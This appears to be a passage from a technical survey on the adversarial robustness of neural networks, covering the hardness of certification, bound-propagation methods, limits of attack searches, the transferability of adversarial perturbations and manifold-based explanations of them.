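Even a rough estimate of the smallest adversarial perturbation can be hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate within a factor of $(1 - o(1))\ln n$ for every network with $n$ units. The result applies to perturbations measured by the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. For 10,000 units, $\ln n$ is about 9.2, though the theorem concerns growing networks and doesn't fix the factor at any one size.

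They also stated a stronger limit on running time that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, there is some $c > 0$ such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, where $n$ is now the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog *Computational Complexity*, Lance Fortnow gives the new method's running time as a polynomial multiplied by

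$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis. Weng and colleagues' limit on running time depends on that hypothesis, so it is no longer supported, although nobody has shown it to be false. The NP-hardness results and the approximation theorem still hold because they don't use the hypothesis.

The refutation doesn't make networks easier to verify in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

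NP-hardness concerns the worst case and doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units. Each unit can be on or off, so checking every combination would have meant up to $2^{300}$ cases, but their method could ignore many of the units. Weng and colleagues reported in 2018 that the method could still take hours to check one input on a network of that size, and that it couldn't handle a small MNIST classifier.

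Their own method computes only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose that, within the perturbation budget, the input $z$ to a ReLU unit can range from $-1$ to $3$. The method replaces the unit's bent graph with two parallel lines, $\tfrac34 z$ below it and $\tfrac34(z + 1)$ above it, then carries such bounds through the network. If the final bounds guarantee that the correct label still scores highest, no perturbation within the budget can succeed. In the 2018 tests, the guaranteed distances were a half to a third of the exact ones on small networks, and the method handled more than 10,000 units within tens of seconds. Such a guarantee covers every direction, but only up to a certain length, and it doesn't identify the directions that succeed beyond that length.

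### What slices and searches can miss

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary. If a perturbation of length 2 succeeds, the boundary is at most 2 away. A failed search gives no lower bound. In the strip network, a search that follows the gradient fails inside the strip because the gradient is zero there, even though the boundary is never more than ½ away.

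Random sampling is even less informative in many dimensions. Suppose a network fails only along directions within 60° of some vector. In two dimensions, a third of all directions qualify, but in 784 dimensions fewer than one in $10^{49}$ do. No feasible number of random samples would find a failing direction, even though the gradient might point along one.

Networks whose regions nearly coincide on a two-dimensional slice can also differ greatly in how easily an attacker can fool them. For example, the scores $x_1$ and $x_1 + 100x_3$ are identical on the slice where $x_3 = 0$, so a plot of that slice would show the same boundary for both. In the full space, the two boundaries meet at more than 89°, and the point $(1, 0, 0)$ is 1 away from the first but only about 0.01 away from the second.

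The order of a search also affects its result. If a flat boundary is at distance 1 and steps of length 5 are allowed, Tramèr and colleagues' formula gives about 25 mutually perpendicular directions that can succeed. A greedy search that takes the shortest perturbation first, then looks only at right angles to it, finds just one, because every remaining direction runs parallel to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues used a greedy search like this and still found many directions, which is good evidence that those boundaries were not flat. But the distances they found are upper bounds on the true distances, and a different search might have found a different set of directions.

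### Will this particular example transfer?

An average transfer rate may be of little use to someone who has only one attempt. Katzir and Elovici give the example of someone trying to pass an airport's face-recognition system, for whom an 80% chance of success may not be good enough. They argue that whether a given perturbation transfers depends on the target's boundary near that input, and that boundary depends partly on random starting weights the attacker can't know. They conclude that predicting transfer is practically impossible without access to the target's weights.

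Their experiments support this only in part. For each MNIST image, they made 100 perturbations and recorded the share of the 100 target networks that each perturbation fooled. These shares had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all perturbations, but on average only 0.02 among perturbations of the same image. An attacker who knows the target's design and training data could therefore train similar networks, see which images are vulnerable and choose one of those.

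On CIFAR-10 the two figures were 0.45 and 0.19. With an average share of 0.36, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.48, and it would reach 0.48 only if every perturbation fooled either all the targets or none. If 0.45 is right, most perturbations came close to one of these extremes, so testing a perturbation on a few home-made copies should predict its success quite well. That is hard to reconcile with Katzir and Elovici's remark that perfect transfer was extremely rare.

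They also repeated the attack from a second source network that differed from the first only in its starting weights. Corresponding perturbations from the two sources had the same outcome on a target about 80% of the time. Agreement fell to 27% when they left out perturbations that fooled no target. This shows that the choice of source matters, but not that any one perturbation's outcome is unpredictable, because the two sources produced different perturbations.

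Their case is stronger when the attacker doesn't know what kind of model the target is. The MNIST perturbations fooled random forests 74% of the time and convolutional networks 8% of the time, and success on one kind of model correlated at only 0.24 with success on the other. Copies of the wrong kind would therefore be a poor guide to which perturbations fool the target.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. The best predictor of individual outcomes that Jiang and Chen found in 2026 was weak and required access to the target. An attacker who can tolerate failures has less need to predict outcomes, as the deepfake experiments showed when many sources supplied perturbations for each image.

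### Two pictures of the same facts

Some researchers hope to find a general pattern in the data instead of in the networks. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, so they may lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, called a manifold. Two models based on this idea both account for small perturbations that look like noise and can fool several networks.

Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, write a two-class score as the product of two factors. One is positive near images of the first class and negative near images of the second. The other depends only on the distance $D$ from the surface:

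$$\phi = \frac{r - D}{r + D}.$$

This factor is 1 on the surface and turns negative once $D$ exceeds $r$. A step of just over $r$ straight off the surface therefore reverses the label, provided the classes are far enough apart that the first factor keeps its sign. If two networks have the same $\phi$, such a step fools both. This holds even if the source network confuses the classes, which would explain why perturbations from inaccurate source networks can still transfer.

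Attacks can also fail in this model. If the surface folds into many layers 0.1 apart and $r$ is 0.2, a short step off an inner layer stays within 0.05 of the nearest layer, so the label doesn't change.

But the model assumes that separately trained networks share the same $\phi$, which is much of what it is meant to explain. Chen and Liu acknowledge that their transfer theorem doesn't fully carry over to ReLU networks that approximate these scores. The model also greatly overstates how often random noise fools a network. If the surface has 50 dimensions in a space of 784 and is nearly flat, about 97% of a random step's length is perpendicular to it, so random noise only slightly longer than $r$ should fool the network almost every time. But random vectors many times longer than the distance to CaffeNet's nearest boundary rarely changed its label.

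The other model is the dimpled manifold hypothesis of Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021). *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) makes it one focus of its mathematical work. The hypothesis is that the decision boundary runs almost along the surface on which the images lie, with shallow dimples that put each training image on its correct side. If the images lie on a horizontal line, the boundary might pass 0.1 below those labelled $+1$ and 0.1 above those labelled $-1$. A short step down then fools the network on images labelled $+1$, and a short step up fools it on those labelled $-1$.

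The two models differ on what happens in the opposite direction. In Chen and Liu's model, moving off the surface in either direction lowers the network's confidence in the correct label. With a dimpled boundary, moving one way lowers that confidence and moving the other way raises it, at least at first. For Liu and colleagues' photograph of an anemone fish, confidence changed in the second way, which favours the dimpled boundary, though this is only one image.

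Dimples alone don't explain transfer, because a surface in a high-dimensional space has many directions perpendicular to it. Suppose the images lie along the $x_1$ axis in three dimensions, and let $g(x_1)$ be $-0.1$ at images labelled $+1$ and $0.1$ at images labelled $-1$. Two networks with scores $x_2 - g(x_1)$ and $x_3 - g(x_1)$ both classify every image correctly, and both have dimpled boundaries. A step of just over 0.1 along $x_2$, down for images labelled $+1$ and up for images labelled $-1$, fools the first network but doesn't change the second network's score. Predicting which perturbations transfer would require adding a rule to the hypothesis for which perpendicular directions training selects.
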